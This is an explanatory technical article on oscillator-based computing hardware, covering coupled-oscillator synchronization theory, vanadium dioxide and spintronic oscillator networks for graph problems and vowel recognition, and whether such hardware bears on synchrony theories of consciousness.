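# Physical oscillator hardware for neural computation, and whether it could meet synchrony theories of consciousness

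## Oscillators, phase and synchronization

An oscillator is a physical system, such as a pendulum clock or a pacemaker cell in the heart, that repeats a cycle by itself while something supplies it with energy. Two physically linked oscillators can speed up or delay each other, and they often end up at a common frequency. Engineers have used this effect to build experimental computers such as oscillatory neural networks, which represent information in the phases of linked oscillators (how far each has got through its cycle) or in their frequencies. The operator sets the links to express a problem, switches the oscillators on, and reads the answer from the pattern they settle into. Builders make the oscillators from vanadium dioxide, tiny magnetic devices or ordinary silicon circuits. *Computing with oscillators from theoretical underpinnings to applications and demonstrators* (Todri-Sanial,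 Delacour and colleagues, 2024) reviews uses from pattern retrieval to combinatorial optimization and machine learning.

Some theories tie consciousness to synchronized oscillation in the brain. A digital computer can calculate such oscillation, but its parts do not oscillate in the pattern it calculates. Hardware that physically synchronizes might satisfy these theories even if a digital simulation does not. Judging this requires knowing what synchronization is physically, most of which can be shown with a pair of clocks.

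### Two clocks on a beam

A pendulum left alone swings less and less and then stops. A pendulum clock keeps going because a falling weight turns a toothed wheel, which gives the pendulum a small push twice per cycle. These pushes replace the energy lost to friction (Goldsztein, Nadeau and Strogatz, 2020, *Synchronization of clocks and metronomes*). If someone knocks the pendulum, it gradually returns to its usual width of swing, because friction damps a swing that is too wide and the pushes build up one that is too narrow.

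Phase, an angle that runs from 0 to 360 degrees over each cycle, behaves differently. A clock knocked a quarter of a cycle ahead stays that far ahead, because nothing inside it pulls the phase back. Even a very weak influence can therefore matter, because its effects on the phase add up over hundreds of swings. A coupling is any physical link through which one oscillator's cycle speeds up or delays another's. An oscillator's natural frequency is the rate at which it cycles when nothing else acts on it, and no two real clocks have exactly the same one.

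The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed synchronization in February 1665, when a slight illness kept him in his room with two clocks he had recently built. He hung a pair of clocks from a board resting on the backs of two chairs. Goldsztein and colleagues recount that however he started them, the pendulums were swinging in antiphase, towards each other and then apart, within about thirty minutes. Huygens called this "an odd kind of sympathy", a phrase that *Huygens' synchronization experiment revisited* (2018) quotes from his letter to the Royal Society. His early guess at the cause was an imperceptible stirring of the air, according to *On the problem of synchronization of identical dynamical systems* (2008). The shared support turned out to be a better candidate, because each pendulum moves the board as it swings and this motion affects the other pendulum.

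### When two oscillators lock

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two phases and ω₁ and ω₂ for the natural frequencies, and let the second oscillator be the faster. In the simplest useful model, each runs at its natural frequency plus a correction that depends on how far apart the phases are:

dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

K is the strength of the coupling, the most by which either oscillator can change the other's rate. When the second is slightly ahead, the first line gains a positive term and the first oscillator hurries, while the second slows down. Now subtract the first line from the second, writing p for the phase difference θ₂ − θ₁ and D for the frequency difference ω₂ − ω₁:

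dp/dt = D − 2K sin p

The factor of 2 appears because each oscillator adjusts to the other. For the pair to lock, p has to stop changing, which means D = 2K sin p. A sine never exceeds 1, so the oscillators can lock only if D is at most 2K. *Exploring Synchronization in Complex Oscillator Networks* (Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows that when D is exactly 2K, the pair slowly approaches a phase difference of 90 degrees, but this state is unstable. A small push past 90 degrees makes the faster oscillator gain another full cycle on the slower one. A dependable lock therefore needs 2K to be larger than D.

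If D = 1 radian per second (a radian is about 57 degrees) and K = 1, the resting condition is sin p = 1/2, and the pair locks with the faster oscillator 30 degrees ahead. A difference of 150 degrees also satisfies the equation but is unstable. A difference just below 150 degrees shrinks to 30, and one just above it grows to 390, which is equivalent to 30.

With K = 0.4, the coupling can offset at most 0.8 of the frequency difference of 1, so p never stops growing. Its growth rate varies from 0.2 radians per second near 90 degrees to 1.8 near 270 degrees. The average, or beat rate, is the square root of D² − 4K², which is 0.6. Although the coupling is too weak to lock the pair, it increases the time the faster oscillator takes to lap the slower one from 6.3 seconds to about 10.5. An experimenter who watched for only a second or two near 90 degrees could mistake the slow drift there for a lock.

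Adding the two equations cancels the sine terms, so a locked pair runs at the average of its natural frequencies. Synchronized oscillators need not be in phase. If their natural frequencies differ, they keep a steady gap between their phases, and if K is negative, so that each pushes the other's phase away, the stable gap is near 180 degrees (antiphase). Whether a real pair locks in phase or in antiphase depends on the physics of the coupling. Metronomes on a rolling platform usually end up in phase, unlike Huygens's clocks, but Goldsztein and colleagues predict that with enough friction on the platform, antiphase would be the only stable arrangement.

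Real clocks follow this outline quite well. Oliveira and Melo (2014), in *Huygens synchronization of two pendulum clocks*, fixed two similar clocks to an aluminium rail on a masonry wall and recorded them for more than three days. In their model, each clock sends a pulse of sound through the support once per cycle, and the minimum coupling needed to lock the pair is again proportional to the frequency difference. The clocks locked about half a cycle apart, and while they were locked their periods, near 1.43 seconds, rose and fell together. A door closing nearby or the lift stopping could break the lock. The faster clock then gained a whole cycle, sometimes two, before the pair locked again, a jump known as a phase slip. *Hydrodynamic synchronization of flagellar oscillators* (2015) gives the general rule that the coupling has to overcome noise as well as the mismatch in frequency.

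### Many oscillators at once

The Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto extended the pair to a population of any size, N, in which every oscillator acts on every other with equal strength:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The sum runs over the whole population, and dividing by N keeps the total pull on each oscillator from growing with population size. (For N = 2, this K is twice the K of the clocks above.) Kuramoto (2026), in *Half a century of the theory of synchronization*, describes the model as a solvable account of the transition to synchrony, meaning a transition in the physics sense, like water freezing. In a very large population whose natural frequencies cluster symmetrically around one value, weak coupling produces almost no synchrony. Past a critical coupling strength, the oscillators nearest the average frequency lock together while the rest keep drifting. The locked group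 pulls harder on the drifting oscillators than scattered ones could, and stronger coupling locks more of them. The critical value of K is 2/(πg), where g is the density of natural frequencies at the centre of the cluster, so oscillators with more similar frequencies need less coupling to synchronize.

Researchers measure how synchronized the oscillators are with an order parameter, r. If each oscillator is drawn as a dot on a circle of radius 1, at the angle of its phase, r is the distance from the circle's centre to the dots' centre of mass. It is 1 when all phases agree and 0 when they are spread evenly round the circle. However, r is also 0 when two equal groups are locked exactly half a cycle apart, even though every oscillator in them is perfectly synchronized. Many oscillator computers produce patterns of this kind.

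Those computers also replace Kuramoto's equal couplings with a separate coupling strength for each pair of oscillators, and the designer encodes the problem or the memory in these strengths. Dörfler and Bullo treat this general case, where there is no longer a simple threshold. They give conditions that guarantee synchronization for an arbitrary layout, but simulations suggest that networks often synchronize with less coupling than the conditions require.

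### Mutual synchronization and its look-alikes

The clocks show mutual synchronization, in which they settle on one frequency and a steady phase difference because each acts on the other. Several other arrangements also produce matching rhythms, and the arguments about consciousness depend partly on distinguishing these cases.

In injection locking, an oscillator takes on the frequency of an outside signal that it does not influence. One of the two coupling terms therefore drops out, leaving dp/dt = D − K sin p. Electrical engineers call this Adler's equation, and *SNIC bifurcation and its Application to MEMS* (2025) retraces how Adler derived it from a pair of tuned circuits. The oscillator now locks only if D is at most K. With D = 1 and K = 0.8, two oscillators that act on each other lock about 39 degrees apart, while an oscillator driven from outside does not lock and drifts at 0.6.

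The phase difference alone is not enough to tell whether the coupling is one-way or mutual. *Coupling functions* (2017) shows that only the sum of the two coupling strengths enters the equation for p, so a one-way coupling of 2 gives the same lock as a coupling of 1 in each direction. The two cases can be distinguished by the common frequency, because a driven oscillator adopts the driver's frequency, while a mutual pair settles between its two original frequencies. Another test is to intervene on one of the oscillators. When Oliveira and Melo stopped one of their clocks, the period of the other became about ten times steadier, which is good evidence that the two had been disturbing each other.

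The parts of a digital chip also switch in rhythm, because a single oscillator sends them all a clock signal. A memory cell has no natural frequency and does not switch without that signal, and its switching does not advance or delay the next cell's. Separate processors, however, can each keep their own clock and continually correct it against their neighbours' clocks. Dörfler and Bullo show that some schemes of this kind obey the same equation as coupled pendulums, so being digital does not by itself prevent a system from synchronizing through mutual coupling.

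Phases can also be simulated, as numbers in a computer that stand for the phases of oscillators. A program for the worked example would store p, add (D − 2K sin p) times a small time step, store the new value and repeat. The stored value would approach 0.52, which is 30 degrees in radians, but nothing in the computer would need to run 30 degrees ahead of anything else. Unlike a pair of clocks, the program could pause overnight between two steps without changing the result.

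### Bits held as phases

Most computers represent information by voltage level, high for 1 and low for 0. In 1954 two people proposed using phase instead. One was the mathematician John von Neumann. In a patent application that year, *Non-linear capacitance or inductance switching, amplifying, and memory organs*, he complained of the heat, bulk and short life of vacuum tubes and suggested replacing them with a resonant circuit, preferably one built around a crystal diode.

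The circuit is powered by a wave. Once the wave is strong enough, the circuit oscillates at half the wave's frequency, so one cycle of the response spans two cycles of the supply. Because the supply cycles are identical, the response can start on either of the two. This gives it two possible phases, half a cycle apart, which can serve as 0 and 1. A faint signal present when the oscillation starts determines the phase. The circuit then holds that phase even if the signal goes away, so it works as a memory. Modern designs such as *OIM* (2019) get a similar pair of phases from second-harmonic injection, which means driving an oscillator at about twice its own frequency.

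*A New Concept in Computing*, a paper written to explain the patent, describes how adding waves can perform logic when three signals feed one circuit. If two signals have one phase and the third has the opposite phase, the third cancels one of the others and the sum keeps the phase of the majority. Delaying a signal by half a cycle negates it, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Majority and negation are enough to build every logical operation. The patent office granted the application in December 1957, after von Neumann's death.

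Engineers in Japan built working computers based on this idea. Eiichi Goto, then a graduate student at the University of Tokyo, invented the parametron in 1954. It too is a resonant circuit driven at twice its frequency, with two phases for the two binary digits. The IPSJ Computer Museum dates his first research report on it to July of that year. The MUSASINO-1 computer ran almost continuously from its completion in spring 1957, according to *The Parametron Digital Computer MUSASINO-1*. The University of Tokyo's PC-1 followed in 1958, with some 4,200 parametrons. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, it took 0.4 milliseconds for an addition and 4.4 for a 36-digit multiplication, and physicists at the university used it for their calculations. Transistors soon proved faster. The survey *Perspectives of Using Oscillators for Computing and Signal Processing* (2018) attributes the parametron's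 decline to the lack of oscillators that were fast, energy-efficient and small enough to put on a chip in large numbers.

Researchers who build oscillator networks today often trace them back to this episode. Pollner, Török and colleagues (2025), in *VO2 oscillator circuits optimized for ultrafast, 100 MHz-range operation*, credit von Neumann with the idea of computing by the synchronization of coupled oscillators, which seems a little generous. His circuits did hold information in phases, but he deliberately kept them from influencing one another in both directions. He divided them into three groups and powered the groups in rotation, so that group A could set group B but B could not set A. The result was an ordinary step-by-step digital computer, which shows that a machine can hold all its bits as phases without any mutual synchronization. In the newer networks, the oscillators are meant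 to influence one another in both directions, and the answer is the state the whole network settles into.

### The question about consciousness

Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or feel pain. A pendulum clock presumably has none. Consciousness is different from intelligence, and a machine could solve hard problems without it. Synchrony theories hold that synchronized or large-scale oscillation is required for consciousness or helps constitute it. If such a theory is true, and a calculated oscillation does not count as an oscillation, then a conventional computer lacks something that consciousness needs, however well its program describes a brain. An oscillator network might have it, depending on what kind of oscillation the theory requires, but the network could still lack something else that consciousness needs.

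## Vanadium dioxide oscillators

Vanadium dioxide conducts electricity poorly at room temperature but abruptly becomes metallic at about 68 °C, and reverts when it cools. Pergament, Velichko and colleagues (2020), in *Electrical switching and oscillations in vanadium dioxide*, measured a thin film whose resistivity fell about a hundredfold at a transition temperature of only 47 °C. Thin films often switch at lower temperatures than single crystals. According to Karg, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Computing with Vanadium Dioxide Oscillator Networks*, doping or alloying can raise the transition temperature by 20 °C or more. This is useful on a chip, where heat from neighbouring circuits could otherwise keep a device from switching back out of its metallic state.

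The crystal structure and the behaviour of the electrons both change at the transition, and physicists disagree about which change drives it. In the cold crystal, the vanadium atoms sit in pairs, and this pairing can open an energy gap that stops electrons from flowing (a Peierls transition). The electrons' mutual repulsion can also hold them in place even where the structure alone would let them move (a Mott transition). Pergament and colleagues think the Mott mechanism is more likely, while Maher, Bernini and colleagues (2024) describe the question as still open in *Highly reproducible and CMOS-compatible VO2-based oscillators for brain-inspired computing*.

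At least at moderate voltages, a current triggers the switch by heating the film to the transition temperature. Pergament and colleagues simulated their device using only the ordinary laws of heating and heat flow, and the simulation matched the measured current-voltage relation to within about 10 per cent. They expect this model to fail in devices smaller than about 20 nanometres.

As the voltage across the device rose, the current jumped about 25-fold at 5.6 volts. The device did not become insulating again until the voltage had dropped to 2.2 volts. The oscillator depends on this gap between the two switching voltages. Much of the gap comes from the heating itself. The heating power is the voltage squared divided by the resistance, so once the film is metallic and its resistance is low, a smaller voltage can keep it hot.

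### One cycle of the oscillator

In the usual circuit, a constant supply V₀ feeds a series resistor R, which connects to the vanadium dioxide device and a capacitor C in parallel, so both have the same voltage across them. While the device is insulating, current through the resistor charges the capacitor, and the voltage climbs until it reaches the upper threshold, V_H. The device then turns metallic, and the capacitor quickly discharges through it. When the voltage falls to the lower threshold, V_L, the device turns insulating and the capacitor starts charging again.

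Engineers call this a relaxation oscillator. Its voltage rises slowly and falls steeply, unlike the smooth swing of a pendulum.

Charging takes up nearly all of the period. If the device stayed insulating, with resistance R_i, the capacitor would approach a resting voltage V∞ = V₀R_i/(R + R_i). The time it needs to climb from V_L to V_H is

t = C · [RR_i/(R + R_i)] · ln[(V∞ − V_L)/(V∞ − V_H)]

and the frequency is roughly 1/t. Pergament and colleagues give an equivalent formula, along with the values for a circuit they built: a supply of 82 volts, a resistor of 50 kilohms, a capacitor of 100 nanofarads, an insulating resistance of 1.1 kilohms, and thresholds of 0.6 and 1.4 volts. The resting voltage is then 1.77 volts. The capacitance times the combined resistance comes to 108 microseconds and the logarithm to 1.16, which makes t about 125 microseconds and the frequency 8 kilohertz (thousand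 cycles per second). The two oscillators they built this way ran at about 6.6 and 6.9 kilohertz, so the formula is some 20 per cent too high. The discharge that it ignores adds only about 5 microseconds, which explains a small part of the error.

The series resistor has to lie within a certain range. If it is too large, V∞ is below V_H, so the capacitor never reaches the upper threshold and the device stays insulating. If it is too small, it lets through enough current to hold a metallic device above V_L, and the device stays metallic. With R_m for the metallic resistance, the circuit oscillates only if

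R_m(V₀/V_L − 1) < R < R_i(V₀/V_H − 1)

For the circuit above, where R_m is 40 ohms, the window runs from 5.4 to 63 kilohms. More generally, the device has to switch out of each state before the circuit can come to rest (Parihar, Shukla and colleagues, 2014, *Synchronization of pairwise-coupled, identical, relaxation oscillators based on metal-insulator phase transition devices*).

### Coupling by resistor, capacitor or heat

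An engineer can couple two of these oscillators just by wiring a component between them. The choice of component largely determines the phase difference at which they lock. A resistor carries current from the oscillator at the higher voltage to the other, which brings their voltages closer and favours locking in phase.

A capacitor passes current only while the voltage across it is changing, so a capacitor connecting two oscillators has its strongest effect when one of them suddenly discharges. The discharge pulls down the other oscillator's voltage and delays it. If oscillator B is slightly behind oscillator A, B is near the top of its climb when A discharges. The voltage rises slowly there, so B needs a long time to make up the loss. When B discharges shortly afterwards, A is near the bottom of its climb, where the voltage rises fast, so A loses little time. The gap therefore widens each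 cycle until the oscillators are about half a cycle apart.

Parihar and colleagues mathematically analyzed two identical coupled oscillators that charge and discharge at equal rates. Coupling them through a capacitor alone produced antiphase locking, while a resistor alone produced in-phase locking. With both components in parallel, both patterns were stable within a narrow range, and the starting voltages determined which one occurred.

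In measurements by Pergament and colleagues, two oscillators did not lock until the coupling capacitor reached 2.5 nanofarads. At 4 nanofarads they locked about 30 degrees apart, which is closer to in phase than to antiphase, and at 48 nanofarads the difference was more than 160 degrees. Their shared frequency fell to 6 and then to 4.6 kilohertz, below both natural frequencies, because the coupling capacitor adds to the capacitance that each oscillator has to charge. Mutual coupling in clocks can be identified by a shared frequency that lies between the two natural ones, but that test fails for these oscillators.

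Heat can also couple oscillators without an electrical connection. Pergament and colleagues placed two devices 21 micrometres apart on sapphire, kept the current through one fixed and varied the current through the other. The two locked nearly in phase at about 1.6 kilohertz over a range of currents. Each discharge releases a pulse of heat, which in their simulation warms the neighbouring device by only 0.7 °C, enough to trigger it if it is already close to switching. *Thermal coupling and effect of subharmonic synchronization* (2020) reports that stronger thermal coupling can also lock the oscillators at different frequencies in a fixed ratio, with chaotic behaviour in between.

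Thermal coupling saves wiring, but its strength depends mostly on the distance between devices, which can't be changed after manufacture. It is also hard to avoid, because nearby devices heat each other. In simulations, its range fell from about 50 micrometres for devices 5 micrometres across to 0.5 micrometres for devices 0.1 micrometres across. Most experimental networks instead couple devices through capacitors, which block steady current and so leave each device's operating voltage undisturbed.

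### How fast they can run

Until 2025, the fastest vanadium dioxide oscillator ran at 9 megahertz (million cycles per second), much slower than simple simulations predict is possible. According to the charging formula, a smaller capacitor always makes a faster oscillator, and with about ten femtofarads, close to the least capacitance a device can have, the simulations reach 10 gigahertz (billion cycles per second).

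Pollner and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to the cables. A signal takes time to travel to the oscilloscope and back, and in simulations 25 centimetres of cable slowed the circuit severely. They rearranged the circuit so that reflections from the instruments no longer mattered, and placed a V-shaped electrode opposite a straight one to confine the switching to a spot about 30 nanometres wide. They also left out the capacitor, so the voltage instead built up in small steps as the signal bounced dozens of times between the device and a resistor 6.5 millimetres away. Their circuits routinely reached 75 to 100 megahertz, and the best reached 167 megahertz.

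At that point, the material limited the frequency. In simulations, moving the resistor closer raised the frequency above a gigahertz, but the real circuits built that way did not oscillate. The voltage changed before the device had finished switching, which left the device stuck in one state. Adding a one-picofarad capacitor slowed the voltage change and restored the oscillation.

A vanadium dioxide device takes longer to return to its insulating state than to leave it. In a circuit running at 103 megahertz, the current took 1.2 nanoseconds to rise and 3.4 to fall. A device can recover in 0.6 nanoseconds after a single, well-chosen pulse, but in an oscillator the voltage never drops to zero and the next pulse of current soon follows. Ten pulses in quick succession lengthened one device's recovery from 6.8 to 16.6 nanoseconds. Pollner and colleagues conclude that frequencies much above 167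 megahertz are unrealistic. In 2020 heat simulations by Pergament and colleagues, even a device 10 nanometres across needed about 3 nanoseconds to switch off, which limited it to about 300 megahertz.

These were single oscillators, and each measurement lasted only about 50 cycles because longer runs could have damaged the samples. Karg and colleagues report that their own devices last more than 10¹² cycles. An oscillator running at 100 megahertz would complete 10¹² cycles in under three hours, so endurance could be important for fast networks.

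### Oscillators and transistors on one chip

Most of these circuits consist of separate parts wired together. In *Monolithically Integrated VO2 Mott Oscillators for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neurons*, Bersano, Masserey and colleagues (2026) instead built vanadium dioxide devices directly above silicon transistors on the same chip, keeping the process below about 430 °C so that the transistors still worked. A transistor replaces the series resistor, and its gate voltage sets the current and therefore the frequency. The oscillators ran at 40 to 410 kilohertz. At the highest frequency, a device used about 8 microwatts, or 18 picojoules per cycle. The capacitance, about 50 picofarads, came from the measuring cable and the oscilloscope, so the integration was not quite complete.

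They also coupled two of the oscillators through another transistor on the chip, which acted as a resistor of about 343 kilohms. They chose the most mismatched pair they had measured and compensated with different supply voltages. Over 5 milliseconds the oscillators averaged 43 kilohertz, with mean frequencies that differed by 0.017 per cent, and their pulses stayed in phase, as expected with a resistor. But the lock was noisy, and each oscillator's frequency varied from cycle to cycle by about a third of its average.

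### Networks of up to nine

Researchers have mostly used larger networks for problems about graphs, sets of nodes joined by links. Each oscillator stands for a node and each coupling capacitor for a link. The capacitors push linked oscillators apart in phase, so the network tends towards a pattern in which linked nodes differ. Parihar, Shukla and colleagues used this for graph colouring, the problem of giving linked nodes different colours while using as few colours as possible, in *Vertex coloring of graphs via phase dynamics of coupled oscillatory networks* (2017).

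Max-cut means dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. It needs exactly two phases, which second-harmonic injection provides. Avedillo, Jiménez and colleagues simulated four oscillators, each coupled to all the others, in *Operating Coupled VO2-based Oscillators for Solving Ising Models*. Without the injected signal, the oscillators settled 90 degrees apart, which gives the four colours this graph needs. With it, they settled into two pairs half a cycle apart, which is a maximum cut.

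*An Ising Hamiltonian Solver using Stochastic Phase-Transition Nano-Oscillators* (Dutta, Khanna and colleagues, preprint 2020, journal version 2021) describes an early machine for max-cut, with eight oscillators on a breadboard. ("Ising" refers to a kind of energy that is lowest when the phases give the best answer.) The team tested it on a ring of eight nodes, with each node also linked to the one opposite. Only 4 of the 128 ways of dividing this graph are optimal, so a random guess would succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

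The machine found an optimal cut in 30 per cent of runs when the injected signal was at full strength from the start, and in 96 per cent when the signal rose gradually over more than 600 cycles. While the signal is weak, noise can still flip an oscillator from one phase to the other, so the network can leave a poor arrangement before the stronger signal fixes the phases. The paper's energy figures, however, come from simulations of a 100-node network at 87 megahertz, about a thousand times faster than the oscillators on the breadboard.

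Maher, Jiménez and colleagues (2024), a group led from IBM's laboratory near Zurich, later used up to nine devices in *A CMOS-compatible oscillation-based VO2 Ising machine solver*. They ran the devices at about 2 kilohertz with capacitors outside the chip. The single-oscillator waveform they published was measured at −53 °C, so these circuits did not all operate at room temperature.

The experimenters tested their networks on three problems, including graph colouring and max-cut. For graph colouring, they used four maps, with three to six oscillators representing countries and capacitors representing borders. The phases settled within 10 cycles. In repeated max-cut runs, the networks settled within 15 cycles and found the best cut in more than 62 per cent of runs on the most densely linked graph and more than 42 per cent on the nine-node graph. Sparse graphs were harder, and the experimenters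 had to adjust the component values for each problem.

Max-3SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses as possible, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. Maher and colleagues used one oscillator for each of those ways, so two clauses needed six oscillators and three needed nine. The success rate reached 75 per cent with six oscillators. A random guess would do equally well, because six of the eight possible assignments satisfy both clauses of the formula they used. The network's task is harder, though, because it has to bring six phases into a consistent pattern, while a guess sets only three values.

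All the Max-3SAT runs settled within 23 cycles, or 11.5 milliseconds at 2 kilohertz. An ordinary processor would be faster at this size, because nine nodes can be divided in only 256 ways and it could check them all in microseconds. Karg and colleagues nonetheless describe convergence in so few cycles as much faster than a traditional computer testing every combination. The case for speed rests on projections for larger networks at tens of megahertz. Maher and colleagues tried raising the injected signal gradually and saw no clear improvement, so the benefit of doing this is also uncertain. They suggest that the natural noise of their devices was already enough for networks this small.

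Only the graph-colouring runs relied on mutual coupling alone. In the max-cut and Max-3SAT runs, injection locking held every oscillator at half the injected signal's frequency, and mutual coupling influenced which of two phases each oscillator took. The common frequency in those runs is therefore not evidence that the oscillators synchronized one another.

### The same device as a spiking neuron

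Bersano and colleagues call their circuits spiking neurons, and many other engineers also use vanadium dioxide to build artificial spiking neurons. These can stay silent until an input arrives, whereas the devices in an oscillatory network keep cycling. A spiking neuron encodes information in whether, when or how often it fires.

The same circuit can rest, fire at random or fire reliably, depending on how its operator sets it. *Phase-Change Materials for Volatile Threshold Resistive Switching and Neuronal Device Applications*, a 2025 review, gives an example in which a transistor controls the current. With 1.8 volts on the transistor's gate, the device rests in its insulating state. At 1.92 volts it fires at random, because its switching thresholds vary slightly from cycle to cycle, and at 2.04 volts it fires reliably. In practice, therefore, the range of settings that produces oscillation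 has no sharp limits. Bersano and colleagues saw the same effect on their chip. Near a limit of the range, the voltage hovered just short of the threshold until noise pushed it across.

A device at rest has no natural frequency, so it cannot synchronize as two clocks do. The coupled pair at 43 kilohertz counts as two oscillators because both devices cycled continuously and kept a nearly steady phase difference. In another experiment on the same kind of circuit, Bersano and colleagues applied square pulses to the gate, and longer pulses produced proportionally more spikes. A circuit can read this output by counting the spikes, without measuring their phase.

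## Spintronic oscillators and pattern recognition

Spintronic oscillators are built from tiny magnets and depend on the spin of electrons as well as their charge. Spin is an electron's built-in angular momentum, and it makes every electron a tiny magnet. These oscillators run at about 150 megahertz to more than 26 gigahertz, while vanadium dioxide oscillators have so far reached 167 megahertz. The smallest spintronic oscillators are 10 nanometres wide.

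### How a steady current keeps a magnet circling

In a ferromagnet such as iron, the spins of many electrons line up. Their combined direction is the magnetization, which can be drawn as an arrow. An arrow tilted away from the surrounding magnetic field circles the direction of the field, much as a leaning top circles the vertical. Damping shrinks the circle until the arrow lies along the field and stops.

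In 1996 the physicists John Slonczewski and Luc Berger predicted that an electric current could make up for the damping, as the falling weight makes up for friction in a clock. The spins in an ordinary current point in all directions, but passing through a thick magnetic layer leaves most of them pointing the same way. If the electrons then enter a thin layer magnetized in a different direction, they transfer angular momentum to it and turn its magnetization. Kumar, Litvinenko and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual synchronization in spin torque and spin Hall nano-oscillators*, write the motion as

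dm/dt = γ(H × m) + T_damping + T_spin

m is the direction of the magnetization, H is the total magnetic field acting on it, and γ is a constant that sets how fast m circles. The first term makes m circle the field, the damping term pulls it towards the field, and the spin term pushes it away from the field if the current flows in the right direction. Above a threshold current, the spin term cancels the damping and m keeps circling for as long as the current flows.

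As the circle widens, the damping increases and the push weakens, so the circle stops growing. After a disturbance, the magnet therefore returns to its usual amplitude but not its old phase, as a pendulum clock does. Under other conditions, the same torque flips the magnetization from one stable direction to another, an effect manufacturers already use in a type of computer memory.

The device's resistance depends on the angle between the magnetizations of its two layers. As one magnetization rotates and the other stays fixed, the resistance rises and falls, so a constant current through the device produces a voltage that oscillates at microwave frequencies.

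### Tunnel junctions and constrictions

Spin-torque oscillators send the current straight through a stack of layers. The most useful kind is the magnetic tunnel junction, in which electrons cross an insulating barrier about a nanometre thick between two magnetic layers by quantum tunnelling. The resistance can double when the layers' magnetizations change from parallel to opposed, so the signal is relatively strong. In *Vowel recognition with four coupled spin-torque nano-oscillators*, Romera, Talatchian and colleagues (2017) used disc-shaped junctions 375 nanometres across, in which the magnetization curls around a core about 12 nanometres wide. Inside the core, the magnetization points out of the plane of the disc. The current makes the core orbit the disc's centre 150 to 450 million times a second.

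Spin Hall oscillators need only a magnetic film on a heavy metal such as tungsten or platinum. The current runs along the films instead of through them. Inside the heavy metal, electrons with opposite spins veer to opposite sides, so spin flows into the magnetic film without a net flow of charge. Engineers cut the films into a bow-tie shape, so the current is dense enough to start an oscillation only at the narrow point, called the constriction.

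Constrictions are easier to make than tunnel junctions, and a single film can hold many of them. Researchers can also observe their oscillations directly with a laser, because no electrode covers them. However, their electrical signal is weak because it comes from a slight dependence of the film's resistance on the direction of its magnetization. *Ultra-large mutually synchronized networks of 10 nm spin Hall nano-oscillators* (Behera, Chaurasiya and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured value of about 0.9 per cent for this effect.

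### Why these oscillators lock easily

In the equations for two clocks, an outside influence could only push the phase forwards or back. In a spintronic oscillator, it can also shift the phase by changing the amplitude, the width of the circle. The frequency depends on the amplitude, so the oscillator runs fast or slow until the width recovers.

Kumar and colleagues describe the size of this effect with a number, ν. It is large if the frequency depends strongly on amplitude or if the amplitude recovers slowly. An outside signal of strength F can lock an oscillator of amplitude a if their frequencies differ by less than

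Δ = (F/a) √(1 + ν²)

With ν = 0, this is the constant K in Adler's equation for injection locking. With ν = 3, the range is about 3.2 times as wide. *Binding events through the mutual synchronization of spintronic nano-neurons* (Romera, Talatchian and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical gain of ten, which corresponds to ν of about 10.

For two oscillators that act on each other with strength Ω, the largest frequency difference they can overcome is

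2Ω √(1 + ν²) |cos(β − arctan ν)|

where β is the phase shift that the influence picks up on its way between them. If ν and β are both zero, this reduces to the result for the clocks. With ν = 3, the best value of β is about 72 degrees, and the range is then 6.3Ω. But with β = 0 the cosine cancels the whole gain and leaves 2Ω, and if β is 90 degrees away from its best value, the pair cannot lock at all. A frequency that depends on amplitude therefore helps two oscillators to synchronize only if the coupling has a suitable delay.

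The delay can also move the common frequency outside the range between the two oscillators' natural frequencies, as a coupling capacitor does with vanadium dioxide oscillators. Noise makes the limits of locking less sharp, because these magnets hold so little energy that heat can cause a phase slip, especially near the edge of the locking range.

### Four kinds of coupling

Wires can couple oscillators electrically. The microwave current from one flows through the others and exerts a small torque on them. This works over millimetres or more, and the experimenter can still set each oscillator's frequency with its own direct current. But it needs a strong signal, which in practice means using tunnel junctions. According to Kumar and colleagues, experimenters have synchronized up to eight oscillators this way.

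The changing magnetic field around a circling magnet also acts on its neighbours, so the magnets can couple without wires or a shared film. This dipole coupling weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. Pillars 100 nanometres apart have synchronized through it.

Spin waves are ripples of tilted magnetization that travel through a magnetic film. They usually provide the strongest coupling between oscillators that share a film and are about 100 nanometres to a micrometre apart. In 2005, two groups used spin waves to synchronize spintronic oscillators for the first time, and one group's oscillators were 500 nanometres apart. The phase shift β grows with the distance a wave travels, so the spacing helps determine whether a pair locks in phase, in antiphase or not at all.

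If the oscillating regions are close enough to overlap, their spins can also align with one another directly through exchange coupling. Kumar and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured how much exchange and the dipole field each contribute to the total coupling between such regions.

### Recognizing spoken vowels

Romera and colleagues used four tunnel junctions to recognize vowels in recordings of 37 women, who each pronounced seven. Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the frequencies that the vocal tract strengthens. Twelve numbers described each recording, giving the three lowest formants at four moments in the vowel.

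A computer turned these twelve numbers into two microwave frequencies, A and B, between 325 and 380 megahertz. Each frequency was a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant. Two microwave sources then sent signals at A and B through a metal strip above the oscillators, and the strip's magnetic field acted on all four oscillators.

The experimenters assigned each vowel a pattern of locking to these inputs. For the vowel in "had", oscillator 1 should lock to A and oscillator 3 to B. For the vowel in "heed", oscillator 4 should lock to B and the others should not lock. The computer read the oscillators' frequencies from the microwave output and counted an oscillator as locked if its frequency was within 0.5 megahertz of an input's.

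Training changed the direct currents through the oscillators and so shifted their natural frequencies. It went as follows:

1. The currents started at random values.
2. At each step, the computer presented one example of every vowel, each from a randomly chosen speaker.
3. Wherever an oscillator failed to lock as it should have, the computer calculated how far its frequency was from the correct input.
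4. It added up these differences for each oscillator and moved that oscillator's current by 0.1 milliamperes, in the direction that reduced the total.

Each change of frequency moved the range of inputs to which an oscillator would lock. After 48 steps, or 336 presentations, the ranges covered most examples of the right vowels and recognition stopped improving. In that run the network recognized 89 per cent of the recordings used for training and 88 per cent of those held back. To get a more reliable figure, Romera and colleagues trained the network five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the recordings. It recognized 84.3 per cent of the held-back vowels on average, against 14 per cent for guessing. Ideal, noise-free oscillators reached 89 per cent on the same test in simulation, so the real devices were close to the best this design can do.

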